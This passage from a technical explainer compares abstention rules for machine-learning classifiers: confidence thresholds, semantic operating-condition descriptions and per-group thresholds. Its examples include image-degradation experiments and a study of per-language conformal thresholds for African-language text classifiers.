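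This result doesn't show that descriptions are uninformative in general. The limits on position and orientation came from a specification rather than from error counts. The network evidently worked about as well outside them as inside, so they defined an operational design domain but not a reliability domain. The dataset also had no information about weather, which might have been more closely related to the errors.

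In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the images. The operating-conditions monitor can't detect this, because the aircraft's position stays the same. The table shows four of the 15 kinds of damage, with coverage and then selective risk for the other two monitors:

| Damage | Error rate with no monitor | Image properties | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 82% | 0%, – | 87%, 89% |
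| Light noise | 32% | 0.2%, 0% | 85%, 33% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 5%, 23% | 83%, 26% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 81%, 41% | 83%, 39% |

In heavy noise, the image-properties monitor stopped the system from classifying any images, while the internal monitor let it classify 87% of them, mostly incorrectly. But the image-properties monitor also stopped the system in light noise, where the network was right about two thirds of the time. The frosted blur apparently didn't change any of the four image properties enough to make the image-properties monitor useful.

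### Comparisons with uncertainty wrappers

The group that developed uncertainty wrappers has also compared them with estimates from inside the model. Gerber and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark in which Jöckel and Kläs tested wrappers against ensembles of networks and found wrappers especially useful in non-ideal conditions, such as limited training data.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) adds conformal prediction to the comparison. This method outputs a set of labels guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Wrappers gave the most reliable error estimates for single predictions, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. Combining the two produced the prediction sets that adapted best to different inputs. These results concern the quality of the error estimates, not how well they rank inputs.

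### A separate threshold in each group

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to divide inputs into groups by their descriptions and choose a confidence threshold for each group. The designer splits the calibration set by group and runs a threshold algorithm on each part. In use, the system identifies an input's group from its attributes and compares the confidence score with that group's threshold. The system abstains if no threshold for the group meets the risk limit or if the calibration set contained no examples from the group.

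The designer must decide whether to limit risk overall or in each group. To maximize coverage at a given overall risk, the system should apply the same cutoff on the probability of error in every group. To give each group a guarantee, it needs a separate limit on selective risk for each one. Suppose that every prediction in one group has a 6% chance of being wrong. A 5% limit in each group excludes that group entirely, but a 5% overall limit may let the system accept predictions from that group if errors are rarer elsewhere.

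The decision tree can also split on information about the model's behaviour, as Groß and colleagues did with the certainty of earlier answers about a traffic sign.

Attributes can also determine how much risk is acceptable. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) found that a driving system performs better if it tolerates more uncertainty in less dangerous situations. A car might act on a prediction with a 3% chance of error when the road is empty but not when it is at a crossing. Attributes would help in this way even with an ideal confidence score, because η_h measures how likely an error is, not how much harm it would do.

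### The reliability contract for African languages

Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, tested separate thresholds on text classifiers for African languages. Their intended user is a ministry or newsroom that can afford only one inexpensive model for all languages and sends doubtful texts to a person. Language is a convenient attribute for setting thresholds because such a system usually needs to identify it anyway to send each text to the right reviewer.

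The aim is a *reliability contract*, under which at most a fraction α of all texts receive a wrong automatic label. Vangala and Navya set α to 10% and use conformal prediction:

1. For each of n calibration texts, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Sort these numbers, and let q be the one in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 99 texts, this is the 90th smallest.
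3. For a new text, list every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If the list contains exactly one label, give it as the answer. Otherwise, send the text to a person.

For example, if q is .7, the list includes every label with a probability of at least .3. A text with probabilities of .80, .15 and .05 gets an automatic label, while one with .60, .35 and .05 goes to a person.

If the calibration texts are representative, the list contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. An automatic label can be wrong only when the list misses the correct one, so at most 10% of all texts get a wrong automatic label. (Vangala and Navya call the share of lists that contain the correct label "coverage". Here it is the *inclusion rate*, and coverage is still the share of texts that the system answers.)

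In their abstract, Vangala and Navya describe the contract as a limit on selective risk, the share of automatic labels that are wrong, but they prove a limit on generalized risk, which counts wrong automatic labels as a share of all texts. A system that answers 15% of texts and gets two thirds of those answers wrong still meets the limit they prove, because its wrong labels amount to 10% of all texts.

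### One threshold or many

The researchers trained one model to sort news in 16 languages into seven topics, and another to label tweets in 12 languages as positive, negative or neutral. Training took less than four minutes on a single processor core. They compared a pooled threshold, calibrated on all the training languages, with a separate threshold for each language, and averaged the results over 30 random splits of the data.

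With the pooled threshold, the average inclusion rate was 90% on both tasks, as intended. But on news, the rate was only 77.5% for Somali and 83.7% for Tigrinya, compared with 96.4% for Nigerian Pidgin. With separate thresholds, every language's rate was between 89.1% and 91.0%.

The table shows the effect on the answers in three cases. The tweet model had no training data in Oromo or Tigrinya, and the pooled threshold used no calibration texts in them:

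| Texts | Pooled: coverage, selective risk | Pooled: wrong labels among all texts | Separate: coverage, selective risk | Separate: wrong labels among all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali news | 90.5%, 20.5% | 18.6% | 57.1%, 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Tigrinya tweets | 16.8%, 62.4% | 10.5% | 5.0%, not reported | at most 5.0% |
| Oromo tweets | 9.3%, 66.2% | 6.2% | 3.2%, not reported | at most 3.2% |

The Somali result shows why it helps to combine a description of the input with a confidence score. The pooled threshold, which was the same for every language, allowed too many errors. A rule based only on language would have had to reject all Somali news to meet a 10% error limit, since the model was wrong on about a fifth of it. With a separate threshold for Somali, the system could answer more than half of the Somali news with an error rate of 5.6%.

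With the pooled threshold, the system met the contract on Oromo because only 6.2% of all Oromo tweets received a wrong label. But two thirds of the answers it gave were wrong, the same error rate as guessing randomly among three labels. A newsroom that acts on those answers needs a limit on selective risk instead, which is the share of answers that are wrong.

Using separate thresholds raised the share of news sent to a person from 6.6% to 10.1% but slightly lowered the share of tweets, from 59.4% to 58.4%. The main change was in how the review was divided among languages. With separate thresholds, people had to review about 85% of Amharic and Xitsonga tweets but only 35% of Igbo tweets.

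### How many labels each language needs

Vangala and Navya recommend 100 to 200 labelled texts per language. The inclusion rate averaged 90% even with 20 texts, but its standard deviation across random splits was six percentage points, compared with about three points for 100 texts and two for 200. An organisation that calibrates once with 100 texts therefore has roughly a one in six chance of an inclusion rate below 87%. More texts also go to people when the calibration set is small. On news, the share was 17.5% with 20 texts per language and 10.9% with all the available calibration data.

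A guarantee on selective risk would require more labels for the difficult languages. As with the COVID-19 X-rays, certifying a 10% limit at 95% confidence takes at least 29 answers without an error. The system answered only 15% of Amharic tweets, so it would need about 190 labelled tweets to get 29 answers, even if it made no mistakes.

The labels also have to come from the kind of text that the system will process. When the researchers calibrated on the tweet collection's official development set and tested on its official test set, the inclusion rate for Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%, even though it had its own threshold. A separate threshold for each language does not correct for other differences between the two sets. The experiments also assume that the system always identifies the language correctly, and Vangala and Navya note that language identification is less accurate for languages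 with little data.

### Side by side

The three rules differ as follows:

| | Confidence threshold | Semantic description | Threshold in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking within a group | As good as the score | None, since all inputs in the group get the same treatment | As good as the score |
| Readability | A number | Conditions that people can know in advance | Conditions, with a number for each |
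| Labelled data | One calibration set | Enough examples of every kind of input | Enough answered examples in every group |
| Unseen conditions | Answers if the score stays high | Abstains if the attributes reveal the change | Abstains if the attributes reveal the change or the score falls |
| Who can audit it | Anyone with the scores and correct labels | Domain experts, and anyone with the attributes and correct labels | Domain experts, and anyone with the attributes, scores and correct labels |

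The main drawback of the combined rule is the number of labels it needs. Certifying a 5% limit on selective risk with 95% confidence takes at least 59 answered examples without an error. Certifying ten groups separately takes at least 590, and if the system answers half of the inputs in each group, the designer has to label about 1,180. As with extra questions in a decision tree, the additional labeling is hard to justify unless the groups differ in selective risk at the same threshold.

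A readable rule is useful even before a system is in service. A road engineer who learns that a car's classifier will not abstain on rainy nights can object, and a driver can plan to take over when it gets dark. Knowing that the confidence threshold is .93 doesn't help either of them much. A readable rule can still be wrong, as the landing study shows, so an auditor also needs error counts.

Results for each group also show which groups abstention affects most. On average, about one news text in ten goes to a person, but the rate is 43% for Somali and under 8% for Nigerian Pidgin. Vangala and Navya recommend treating a high rate as a reason to collect more training data in that language rather than relax its limit.
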